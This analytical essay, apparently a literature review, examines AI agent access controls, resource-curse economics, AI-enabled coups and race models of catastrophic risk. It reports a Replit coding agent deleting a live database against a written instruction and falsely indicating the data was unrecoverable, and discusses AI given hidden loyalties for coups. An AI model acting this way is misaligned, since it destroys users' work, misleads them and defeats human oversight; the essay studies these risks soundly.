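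Other surveys have produced very different numbers. Alger (2026), in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, reports research by the vendor Cequence Security and the firm Enterprise Management Associates. Only a third of agents were limited to the access their task required, yet 94% of respondents were confident that their own agents had no more than they needed. Respondents may see excess access as a problem at other companies, in which case opinion surveys are a poor way to measure it.

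Estimates of the resulting harm also vary. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), commissioned by the vendor Zenity, found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions and 47% had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Five days later, the Alliance published another survey, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), in which 65% reported such incidents. Neither percentage is a good measure of damage, because an "incident" can be anything from a blocked request to a stolen database.

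### What the breach data add

Choi's other main figure comes from IBM (2025), whose annual study covered 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. In 13% of them, or about 78, the breach involved an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls for AI. The 97% figure means little unless we know how many of the other organisations had such controls.

Of the 602 breached organisations in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about a fifth reported an AI-related breach, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the whole sample, 40% said they used access controls on AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, roughly 4% of organisations with controls had an AI-related breach, compared with roughly 31% of those without.

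This difference is large, but access controls may not account for all of it. A company whose AI system has been breached is likely to conclude that its controls weren't proper. Companies with good AI controls probably also have better security in general. The sample contains only organisations that had suffered some kind of breach, and IBM sells security products. The comparison supports the view that access controls help, but it doesn't show that a more capable model makes a breach more likely or more costly.

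Some of the findings suggest that capability was not the main cause of the incidents. IBM reports that the choice of model mattered less than the security of the systems around it. Common causes included misconfigured cloud services and weaknesses in connected software. Organisations had similar incident rates whether they used open-source models or bought AI from a vendor.

A direct test would compare the same agents' permissions before and after a firm upgraded the model they run on. If the permissions stayed the same, the upgrade might make the firm safer, because poor model performance is a common trigger of damage, according to OWASP. If the firm quickly extended the permissions, Choi's assumption would have much better support.

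### Cases of damage from excess access

Choi opens his paper with an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code agent to automate major stages of their work. The attackers were directing the agent and deliberately misusing it, so the case shows that capable AI can make attacks worse, but it doesn't show that deployers give their own systems too much access.

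In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. The agent could change the live database, and Lemkin had told it in writing to make no more changes without permission. It deleted the database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It also produced a message saying that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

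No technical barrier separated the agent from the live data, and a written instruction works only if the model follows it. OWASP recommends that the database or other connected system, not the model, decide whether to allow an action. The problem was clearly excess access rather than excess capability. The same agent with access only to a test copy would have destroyed nothing of value, and a better model might have obeyed the instruction.

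An AI system's access can also cause harm when the AI makes no mistake. In August 2025, intruders stole access tokens, which work like passwords between programs, from the AI chat assistant Drift. Companies had connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce, and the intruders used the tokens to copy data from there. Google's security researchers estimated that the thefts may have affected more than 700 organisations. The copied data included support cases, which a sales assistant has little need to read. Narrower or shorter-lived access would have limited the loss. Even a website chat assistant, which is far from frontier AI, can hold access that could do a great deal of harm if stolen.

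### Least privilege and what it costs

Security engineers' standard answer to these problems is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. An assistant that recommends products can have permission to read the product list and nothing else. It then can't change an order or open a customer's file, however capable the model becomes.

In Choi's model, completely separating capability from exposure removes the fall in profit. With λ = 4 and μ = 5, the firm's profit rises from 2 to 18 at a capability of 4, and from 4.5 to 60.5 at a capability of 9. Good controls are therefore worth more to a firm with better AI. But these figures hold only if the AI remains just as useful with less access. The assistant that only summarises mail does, but one that has to send replies or renew prescriptions doesn't, because its usefulness depends partly on its access.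 Least privilege removes excess access with little loss of usefulness, but a deployer who wants the AI to do consequential work still has to accept some exposure.

Giving each agent its own login also takes time. When Baron asked how much engineering work a typical agent needs for authentication and managing its login details, about a third of respondents didn't know. Of those who gave an estimate, around 40% said four days or more. At five days each, a company with 50 agents would need 250 working days, or about a year of one engineer's time, not counting the work of deciding what each agent should be allowed to do. An existing employee's login is available immediately, which helps explain why so many agents use one.

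Choi shows that a firm may reasonably leave part of the problem unsolved. He supposes that reducing λ by an amount I costs kI²/2, so each further improvement is more expensive than the last. The firm with λ = 4 and a capability of 4 earns 2. If k is 5, its best choice is to reduce λ only to about 3.4, which raises its profit to 2.5 after costs. If k is 4, its best choice is to eliminate breach losses, for a profit of 8.5. Nobody can do that in practice, but the example shows that a modest subsidy or a cheaper tool could move a firm from a small reduction in λ to a very large one. This is because a firm with lower losses deploys more AI, and so gains more from each further improvement.

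AI may also make the controls cheaper. IBM reports that using AI and automation in security saved an average of $1.93 million per breach. Organisations that use these tools probably differ from the rest in other ways, so the tools may not account for the whole saving. Choi leaves the possibility of cheaper controls out of his model, but acknowledges that it could counteract the fall in deployment.

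When an agent needs dangerous permissions, the usual safeguard is human approval, which 53% of organisations in Baron's survey require for high-impact or sensitive actions. Reviewing requests takes up time the agent was supposed to save, and a reviewer with too many may approve them without reading them. OWASP also suggests monitoring agents and limiting how many actions they can take in a given time. A mail assistant restricted to twenty messages an hour could still send a confidential file to the wrong person, but the limit would give someone a chance to stop it before it sent a thousand messages.

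## When money or power outgrows the institutions that hold it

A company can limit its mail assistant to twenty messages an hour because someone there has authority over whoever runs the assistant. A government answers only to voters, courts and auditors, who may be too weak to control it. If its money or power grows faster than their ability to check it, the increase may benefit the people in office at everyone else's expense. Economists have decades of data on this from oil revenue, budget transfers and foreign aid, and arguments that AI could have a similar effect draw on their work.

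A windfall is money that a government receives without taxing its own people. It can weaken accountability, because a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers has less reason to please them. It can draw people away from useful work and into competing for the money. It can also overload the administration, for example when a ministry with enough engineers to supervise 50 building contracts suddenly has to supervise 200.

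### Bigger budgets for Brazilian towns

In *The Political Resource Curse* (2012), Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues model a mayor who divides a budget between public services and himself. Voters can't see what he takes, so they judge his competence by the services he provides. Suppose they expect a mayor of average competence to take 10 from a budget of 100. If he takes 15, services fall from 90 to 85 and he looks 5.6% less competent than average. With a budget of 200, the same extra theft cuts services from 190 to 185 and he looks only 2.6% less competent. He loses fewer votes for each dollar he steals from the larger budget, so he steals more. The prospect of stealing more also attracts candidates who have less to lose from a scandal, and these weaker opponents make it even safer for him to steal.

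Brazil is a good test case because federal transfers to towns jump at fixed population thresholds. A town of 10,189 people is entitled to a third more than an otherwise similar town of 10,188 in the same state. Brollo and colleagues compared towns on either side of seven such thresholds. They measured corruption from 1,202 audits of towns that the federal government had picked by lottery, and used a larger sample for the election results.

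| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of 10% more in transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with any irregularity, including bad administration | 79% | +4.7 points |
| Towns with a severe irregularity, such as fraud or rigged bidding | 46% | +7.3 points |
| Share of audited money involved in severe irregularities | 2.1% | +0.9 points |
| Opponents with a college degree | 44% | −2.7 points |
| Mayors re-elected, among those who stood again | 59% | +4 points |

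Weaker accountability explains these results better than overload does. If overworked clerks were the main problem, careless administration should have increased most, but severe violations increased more. However, the broader category already included 79% of towns, so it had less room to grow. Exposure before an election hurt corrupt mayors less where transfers were larger, as the model predicts.

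Even so, most of the extra money seems to have been free of serious corruption. These transfers supply about 40% of a town's revenue, so increasing them by 10% adds about 4 to a budget of 100. Severe irregularities would then affect about 3.1 instead of 2.1, leaving about 3 of the extra 4 unaffected. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the audited money is typical of the whole budget.

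Litschig and Morrison (2013) found in *The Impact of Intergovernmental Transfers on Education Outcomes and Poverty Reduction* that extra transfers to Brazilian local governments in the 1980s brought large benefits. Spending per head rose by about 20% over four years. Schooling rose by about 7% and literacy by about 4 percentage points, while the poverty rate fell by about 4 percentage points. Brollo and colleagues say that their own results are compatible with better public services, and that "curse" refers only to the damage to politics. The transfers made government more corrupt, but no one has shown that they made the towns worse off overall.

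The size of the political damage is also uncertain. VoxEU's *The political resource curse* had earlier put the effect on the broad measure of corruption at 12 points rather than 4.7. Jiang (2024), in *The Political Resource Curse Redux*, re-analysed a smaller sample and again found more severe corruption, but no reliable effect on opponents' education or on re-election, which may be due to the smaller sample. In another of Jiang's estimates, towns that received more than their entitlement had less irregular spending, not more. Jiang suggests that higher levels of government may have favoured well-run towns.

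### Resources, institutions and growth

In 2006, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, offered an explanation of why oil and minerals seem to impoverish some countries and enrich others. In their model, entrepreneurs choose between producing goods and grabbing a share of the country's resource income. For each dollar of that income that a grabber gets, a producer gets λ dollars. Good institutions, such as honest courts, bring λ closer to 1 and leave little reason to grab. Everybody produces as long as resource income stays below

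R* = P × λ/(1 − λ),

where P is the total profit from production when nobody grabs. Above R*, some entrepreneurs switch to grabbing. This harms the remaining producers, because producers are one another's customers.

The table gives total profits and resource income for 100 entrepreneurs. In this illustration, each producer earns 0.8 from production plus 0.2 times the share of entrepreneurs who produce, so P is 100.

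| Resource income | Total income, λ = 0.1 | Total income, λ = 0.3 | Total income, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 40 | 104 | 140 | 140 |
| 60 | 99 | 137 | 160 |
| 80 | 92 | 130 | 180 |

With the weakest institutions, income starts to fall once resources exceed 11, and resources of 60 leave the country poorer than it would be with none, a net harm. With λ at 0.3, income starts to fall above 43, but a country with resources of 80 is still much richer than it would be with none. With λ at 0.5, income doesn't fall at any resource level in the table. Institutions therefore limit how much a country can use, as absorptive capacity does for a firm.

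Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They rated institutions from 0 to 1 for the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risk that the government would seize property or break contracts. They measured resources by the share of primary exports, such as minerals and crops, in national income. Their regression multiplies the two measures together, so that the effect of resources can vary with the quality of institutions:

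effect of resources on annual growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality.

In a country whose institutions score 0.5 out of 1, growth is about 0.7 percentage points a year slower if resource exports are larger by 10% of national income. The effect reaches zero at a score of 0.93, and 15 of the 87 countries scored at least that, including Norway, Canada and Australia. With a perfect score, the same increase in exports adds only 0.1 points of growth, so the regression suggests that good institutions mostly prevent harm rather than turn resources into a large benefit.

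The 0.93 threshold is not very stable. Counting only minerals lowers the threshold implied by the coefficients to 0.60. Leaving out African countries raises it to 0.99, and the interaction is no longer significant at the 5% level. The regression supports the claim that weak institutions make resources harmful. But it assumes that the effect of resources is linear for any given quality of institutions, so it does not test for a ceiling like R*, above which more resources start to do harm.

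Critics doubt that there is a general resource curse. A country that has failed to develop other industries will have a high share of primary exports even if its mines are modest, so low growth may make a country look rich in resources, rather than resources causing low growth. In 2008, Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte instead measured the value of resources in the ground and found that it was associated with faster growth. In a 2016 meta-analysis by Tomas Havranek and colleagues, about 40% of studies found that resources harmed growth, 40% found no effect and 20% found a benefit.

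The evidence of political effects is stronger for oil than for other resources. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum keeps authoritarian regimes in power longer and increases some types of corruption. He also links it to the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions. But in a 2011 study that followed individual countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for resource income to make countries more authoritarian.

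### Can a country receive too much aid?

Foreign aid is closer than oil to a grant in the sense used here, because a donor decides how much to give. The World Bank's report *Assessing Aid* assumed that aid does harm above a certain level. Lensink and White (2001) tested this assumption in *Are There Negative Returns to Aid?* and found evidence of harm at high levels of aid. But the result depended on the countries in the sample and the form of the equation, and the threshold seemed much higher than the World Bank had assumed.

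Researchers often look for such a turning point by including both aid and aid squared in a regression. Suppose that aid worth A% of national income changes annual growth by

0.2A − 0.004A²

percentage points. The benefit peaks at 2.5 points when aid reaches 25% of national income. Between 25% and 50%, more aid is excessive, but the country still grows faster than it would with none. Only above 50% does aid do net harm. A small change in the estimate moves these points a long way. If the second coefficient is 0.003 instead of 0.004, the peak moves from 25% to 33%.

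The method can also produce a turning point that doesn't exist. If the benefits of aid level off but never fall, the best-fitting curve of this kind may still bend downwards because it cannot stay flat. Few countries receive enough aid to show which shape is right. According to Roodman (2004), all the competing accounts of aid and growth he reviewed depended on the significance of a quadratic term, which can be aid squared or aid multiplied by another variable, such as the quality of policy. Nkusu (2004) also objected to the theory, arguing in *Are there Negative Returns to Aid?* that Lensink and White's model failed to show how negative returns could arise.

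A quasi-experiment gives better evidence on moderate amounts of aid. tralac's *Does foreign aid have a positive effect on growth?* describes research on countries that became too rich for the World Bank's cheapest loans. Other donors tend to cut their aid at about the same time, and the researchers used this drop to estimate that aid has a substantial positive effect on growth. These countries are not the ones receiving the most aid relative to their economies, so the study doesn't settle whether very large amounts do harm. But cutting aid across the board for fear of excess would probably do more harm than good.

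### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that advanced AI could weaken the incentive to invest in people in many countries, as oil has in some. Modern states pay for schools and hospitals partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI could do most work more cheaply than people, states and companies would earn their income from AI systems instead of from people's work.

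Suppose a state collects 30% of what people produce, and schooling that costs the state 1 raises a pupil's lifetime output by 5. The treasury gets back 1.5, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue pays for the school. If competition from AI cuts the gain in output to 2, the treasury gets back only 0.6 and that ruler closes the school, though the country loses 2 in output to save 1. A government that answers to parents would keep it open. The curse therefore requires both that people lose much of their value as workers and that their rulers can ignore them. Drago and Laine expect the first to lead to the second, because workers nobody needs can't bargain by striking.

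The evidence from oil supports only part of this argument. Ross found that oil helps existing autocracies survive, which doesn't show that new wealth would turn a democracy into an autocracy. Mehlum and colleagues note that earlier research found at most a weak effect of resources on the quality of institutions. Norway already had strong institutions when it discovered oil, and it remained a democracy. No state yet gets most of its income from AI, so nobody can test the argument directly.

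AI resembles oil most closely if a few companies and data centres earn most of the money. A government can tax or seize those companies and data centres more easily than it can manage millions of independent workers. *The Resource Curse and its Potential Reversal* (Boschini, 2012) distinguishes between institutions that let people capture a resource and physical features that make some resources easier to capture than others. A large data centre is physically easier to capture than a model that anyone can download and run.

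The comparison between AI and oil fails if AI is cheap and widely available. An oil field earns large profits because competitors can't make another one. If several developers sell similar models, competition may pass most of the gains to users and leave little profit to fund a government. Unlike oil income alone, AI can also make nurses and builders more productive, which gives the state more reason to train them.

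Governments might even lose money on AI instead of gaining revenue from it, a danger that the intelligence curse leaves out. TRAILS's *AI Could Become the 'New Steel' as Overcapacity Risk Goes Unnoticed* compares national AI programmes to steel industries that governments kept supporting when the world already had too much steel. It warns that some governments or firms may neglect safeguards to attract investment. The commentary gives no data on AI overcapacity.

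AI could be more dangerous than oil in one respect, because it might eventually let a ruler do without soldiers. An oil-rich ruler can pay soldiers, but he still needs them to obey. AI's effect on power therefore matters as well as its effect on income.

### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty depends on a balance between the state and society. A state that is too weak can't protect people from feuds, local strongmen or oppressive customs, while one that is too strong for its society can oppress them itself. The corridor is the range between these extremes, where the state can enforce the law and citizens can control the state.

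A country stays in the corridor only if the state and society both keep getting stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who says you have to run just to stay in the same place. In a separate mathematical model, they treat the relationship as a contest. Each side has the most reason to invest in its own strength when the two are evenly matched, and a side that has fallen far behind tends to give up. In their model, the state becomes most capable in the balanced outcome because pressure from citizens makes it work harder, which suggests that checks on a government can make it more capable in the long run.

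A simpler calculation shows why no fixed amount of state power is right for every country. Suppose a state of strength s leaves 10 − s units of harm unprevented, and abuses of power add (s − c)² units once s exceeds society's strength, c.

| Strength of the state (s) | Harm if c = 4 | Harm if c = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 12 | 3 |
| 10 | 36 | 9 |

In each column, harm falls and then rises as the state gets stronger. A state of strength 7 is worse than no state at all for the weaker society but close to ideal for the stronger one. A country with a state of strength 4 and a society of matching strength can therefore gain from a stronger state, but only if its society gets stronger too.

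The theory explains a wide range of history partly because it is flexible. Historians have no agreed measure of how strong a society is, and someone who already knows that a country became a dictatorship can easily conclude that its society was too weak. This makes it hard to predict how much AI it would take to push a particular country out of the corridor.

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier apply the theory to artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work, in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They argue that it could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule, or companies and private groups could become so much more capable than the government that it could no longer govern them. Bullock and colleagues expect these changes to work through officials'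 individual decisions, the structure of agencies, and the ways citizens influence policy.

A government agency could have too much AI for enforcing rules and too little for listening to the public. A camera system that fines every offence is more consistent and less open to bribery than a police officer who can let a driver off with a warning, but it also removes a person who might refuse to enforce an unjust law. A regulator that asks the public to comment on a new rule may receive a million messages written by a company's AI, and without good tools of its own, it can't find the few hundred written by real people.

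### Too little AI in government, or too much in a few hands

The research organisation Forethought published two works in 2025 that seem to give opposite advice. *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US federal government is adopting AI too slowly. This could leave regulators unable to supervise companies that work much faster than they do. A government with little expertise of its own may also come to depend on its suppliers and be easily influenced by them. If it waits for a crisis, it may have to automate in a hurry, with little time for testing. The essay recommends starting earlier, partly because gradual adoption is safer, but without sacrificing security for speed.

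More AI won't help much where something else causes the delay. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, imagines the US government's personnel office using AI to read scanned retirement files. Staff would still have to fetch paper records from underground storage in Boyers, Pennsylvania, so retirees would wait almost as long. Lewis calls this "faster inefficiency" and says it can make matters worse, but her example shows only that the benefits of AI can be small. Her stronger evidence of harm concerns money. Agencies hire contractors for most computing work and often have to spend their whole budget by a deadline, so they have little reason to look for a cheaper solution, and taxpayers pay for tools that do them little good.

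*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about a few people using AI to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, an attempted coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems that obeyed whoever was in charge replaced those forces, there would be no soldiers to refuse such an order.

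Davidson and colleagues identify several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace human staff with AI that is loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI developer could give a system a hidden loyalty that would remain after the government began using it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers. The argument depends on AI being able to replace people in most of the work of a coup. Anyone attempting one would also face rival agencies, foreign governments and a hostile public, any of which might have capable AI too. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so its probability is a matter of judgement.

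A leader who uses AI for a coup is misusing it, and managing it better would only help him. But when the deployer is the whole state, its absorptive capacity includes the ability of courts, legislators and officers to stop its leader. A state without that ability has more AI than it can use safely, even if every system works perfectly. For a private user, by contrast, checking an AI mostly means catching its mistakes.

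Both works could be right, because a government contains many deployers with different needs. In 2025, *The AI Adoption Gap* reported that the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. A benefits office can have too little AI while a military command has too much for anyone outside it to supervise. The two dangers can also make each other worse. If civilian regulators can't understand what AI companies are doing, they are less likely to notice a hidden loyalty or a group keeping a powerful system to itself.

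But the two aims conflict over staffing. A government that replaces a thousand officials with AI may serve the public faster and more cheaply, but it also loses a thousand people who could refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about one. The loss is probably small if those officials process parking permits, but it could be very large if they command armed drones, count votes or carry out arrests.

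### Checks that would have to keep pace

In Brazil, audits were a weaker check on mayors with larger budgets. A government that does more with AI would therefore need stronger auditing to keep the same level of control. If AI raises the number of decisions an agency makes from 10,000 to 100,000 a year and its auditors still examine 500, the share they examine falls from 5% to 0.5%. AI could help auditors, legislators and courts keep up if they get it when the agency does and don't have to rely on the agency to explain the results.

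Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI in government and the armed forces obey the law instead of any individual, and that independent experts test systems for hidden loyalties. No existing test is guaranteed to find a well-hidden loyalty. They also want more than one group to have access to the most capable systems. If the legislature, the courts and several agencies can all use them, no single office has a decisive advantage. But each new user is another target for thieves, and governments and companies may be reluctant to share access while racing rivals.

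Buying from several developers would reduce the damage from a flaw or a hidden loyalty in any one of them. Lewis adds that agencies need their own AI experts, because a contractor left to define the problem will tend to define it as something it can sell. Neither measure would prevent the intelligence curse, which arises when people lose their value as workers. Drago and Laine propose spreading AI that makes ordinary people more productive, reducing the risk of catastrophe in ways that don't concentrate control, and strengthening democratic institutions.

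Institutions may be easier to strengthen before the money or power arrives, as in Norway. In the model of Mehlum and colleagues, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 lifts the ceiling on useful resource income from 11 to 43. If a country receives 40 before it makes that reform, some of its entrepreneurs have already become grabbers and have a reason to oppose it.

Too many checks can also do harm. Lewis blames much of the US government's slowness on excessive risk management and on rules that make several offices approve the same decision. Requiring a fifth signature on a pension claim delays the pension without making a coup harder. Requiring a second person's approval before armed drones can act also causes some delay, but it guards against a far greater harm.

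## How extra capability can raise catastrophic risk among rivals

A government that makes a second person approve every strike by its armed drones may drop that rule if a neighbour's drones act faster. Even if the neighbour handles its drones carefully and never uses them, it might still make the region more dangerous by making the first government willing to take more risks. Most research on such reactions is theoretical, and shows how a capability that is safe in one actor's hands can raise everyone's risk, but not how often this happens.

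### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

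Suppose that there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the laggard s(1 − e). The laggard therefore stays out only if

s ≤ Δ/e.

A leader that wants to keep its lead can be no safer than this, so the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, where Δ is the lead and e is enmity. The risk is zero if the lead is at least as large as e. The table applies the formula to a Team A with a capability of 1 and enmity of 0.8.

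| Team B's capability | Gap between the teams | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

Without a rival, either team would take every precaution, so B could safely use any of these capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this example, but it follows from their formula. Risk rises as B catches up and falls once B pulls ahead, which is the reverse of a U-shaped harm curve. A moderate grant to B is therefore worse than either a small or a very large one. A donor who hopes to put B far ahead also has to get it past the stage when the teams are close in capability before either team finishes.

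Knowing more about a rival can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A larger µ makes skill more important relative to cutting corners. Their formulas give these average risks for two teams.

| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
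| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the last row, a team that knows neither side's capability has no reason to reduce its safety. Lowering its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but also adds a point of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. If both capabilities become public, teams that are close together cut their safety sharply, and teams that are far apart can't offset the added risk because they were already completely safe.

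Openness looks less dangerous in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024). In its model, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues assume an extreme case, in which even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Anyone advising rivals to keep their progress secret would first need to know how decisive the real race is.

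The other two influences on risk, the number of teams and the enmity between them, are simpler. With public information, µ = 2 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. Keeping two teams but halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk from 42% to 23%. These percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues used no data on actual teams.

### When helping a laggard makes a race safer

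*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is a preliminary paper on races to deploy new military technology. Unlike the teams in the model above, its states can wait until they understand the technology better. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

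In one example, a state that deploys AI at the limit of its knowledge has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, but only a 1% chance if it holds back by one step. A laggard one step behind can deploy only a basic version, which is already at its limit and so carries the 11% risk. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version at 1% risk. Helping it catch up therefore cuts its risk per attempt from 11% to 1% if it would have deployed anyway, but raises the risk from zero to 1% if it would have waited.

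Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard gambles when enmity is high and its basic version has a reasonable chance of winning. A state that is hopelessly behind tends to give up, and one that has drawn level can be careful. The most dangerous laggard is in between, strong enough to win by cutting corners but too weak to win otherwise. When enmity is lower, or the basic version is unlikely to succeed, the laggard waits, and helping it catch up makes the race riskier.

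Making the technology safer can also raise the overall risk of disaster. In another of their examples, enmity is fairly low and the version one step below the most powerful carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the most powerful version carries a 21% risk, both states wait while one is ahead, and they use the 5% version if they draw level. If engineers reduce the 21% to 16%, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they can, and the overall risk goes up. Further improvements bring it down again only because the states now deploy that version whatever happens.

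Stafford and colleagues chose these percentages as inputs, and they are not estimates for any real weapon. Where the model has several possible outcomes, they focus on the least dangerous one, so real rivals could end up with a more dangerous one. They warn against reading the results as a general case for helping laggards or withholding safety research. Reducing enmity is more reliable, since it never raises the minimum risk in their model. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager suggest a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

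### When attackers and defenders both get better tools

An AI that finds software flaws can serve the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. In their example, a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, which on average number

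A × (1 − D/N).

Suppose the system has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the defender will have found about one of the attacker's 10, leaving nine to exploit. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 left to exploit. If each finds 90, the attacker again has nine, and if each finds all 100, none are left. Equal growth in investment therefore favours attack until both sides have found half the flaws, and defence after that.

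This reversal happens only when both sides' capabilities grow. If only the defender increases its effort, the number of usable flaws always falls, which is the argument for giving cyber defenders early access to a new model. If the defender finds 50 flaws while the attacker still finds 10, the attacker can use only five of those 10.

Attack gains first and defence later only if the defender starts with gaps that an attacker can exploit but can eventually cover every point of attack. Covering a point must also make it safe, and the attacker must be unable to win without getting through somewhere. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors will produce two hits on average, and 100 against 100 will produce 20. Garfinkel and Dafoe also doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with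 a solid wall of interceptors, since the interceptors would get in one another's way.

Software may fail the test too, because defenders don't fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a share p of them, and both sides find x of the system's N flaws, the attacker can use x(1 − px/N). This number peaks at x = N/(2p). If p is below one half, the peak is above N, so attackers keep gaining until both sides have found every flaw. Open-source maintainers have so far patched well under half of the flaws reported to them from Anthropic's scans, so better tools for finding flaws won't cause the reversal unless repairs also speed up.

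Garfinkel and Dafoe did not fit their model to data. The best evidence they cite, a 2017 RAND study, tentatively supports the view that attackers seldom rediscover flaws that defenders have found. The model predicts such low overlap when both sides have found only a small share of the flaws, and at that stage extra effort by both favours attack. Automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders.

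In theory, a shift in advantage from defence to attack isn't always bad for states as a whole. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. With a moderate attacking advantage, states need large arsenals to deter each other, and any war is large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and smaller.

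### Growing rich enough to pay for safety

If new technology keeps adding dangers, it might seem that a society can only become less safe as it advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that the danger of a civilisation-ending catastrophe may instead rise and then fall. In their model, technology A sets the most that a society could consume, and a planner decides what fraction x of this it actually consumes, giving up the rest for safety. The risk of catastrophe in a given year is proportional to

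A^α × x^β,

where β is greater than α, and both are above zero. Better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same, but the planner can offset this by lowering x.

The table uses α = 1 and β = 2. It assumes that when consumption doubles, each additional unit is worth a quarter as much, that the value the planner places on the future stays constant, and that it first becomes worthwhile to put resources into safety when technology reaches eight times its starting level.

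| Technology (A) | Fraction consumed (x) | Consumption | Yearly risk (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 64 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| 512 | 1/16 | 32 | 2 |

A poor society gains a lot from consuming more and so accepts new dangers. A rich one gains much less, and can halve its risk while still doubling its consumption. The fall in risk comes from the assumption that a planner responds sensibly to this declining value of consumption. If the value of a little more consumption shrinks as C^(−γ), where C is consumption, the same calculation makes yearly risk proportional to

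A^(−(γ − 1)(β − α)/(β + γ − 1)).

The risk falls as technology improves only if γ is greater than 1. At γ = 1, when doubling consumption halves the value of a little extra consumption, the risk levels off and never falls.

A single planner is a strong assumption when several states are racing. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, includes the objection that fear of conquest can make states spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this objection. In that model, the winner's safety depends on its lead and on enmity, not on wealth, so two very rich rivals could be just as reckless as two poor ones.

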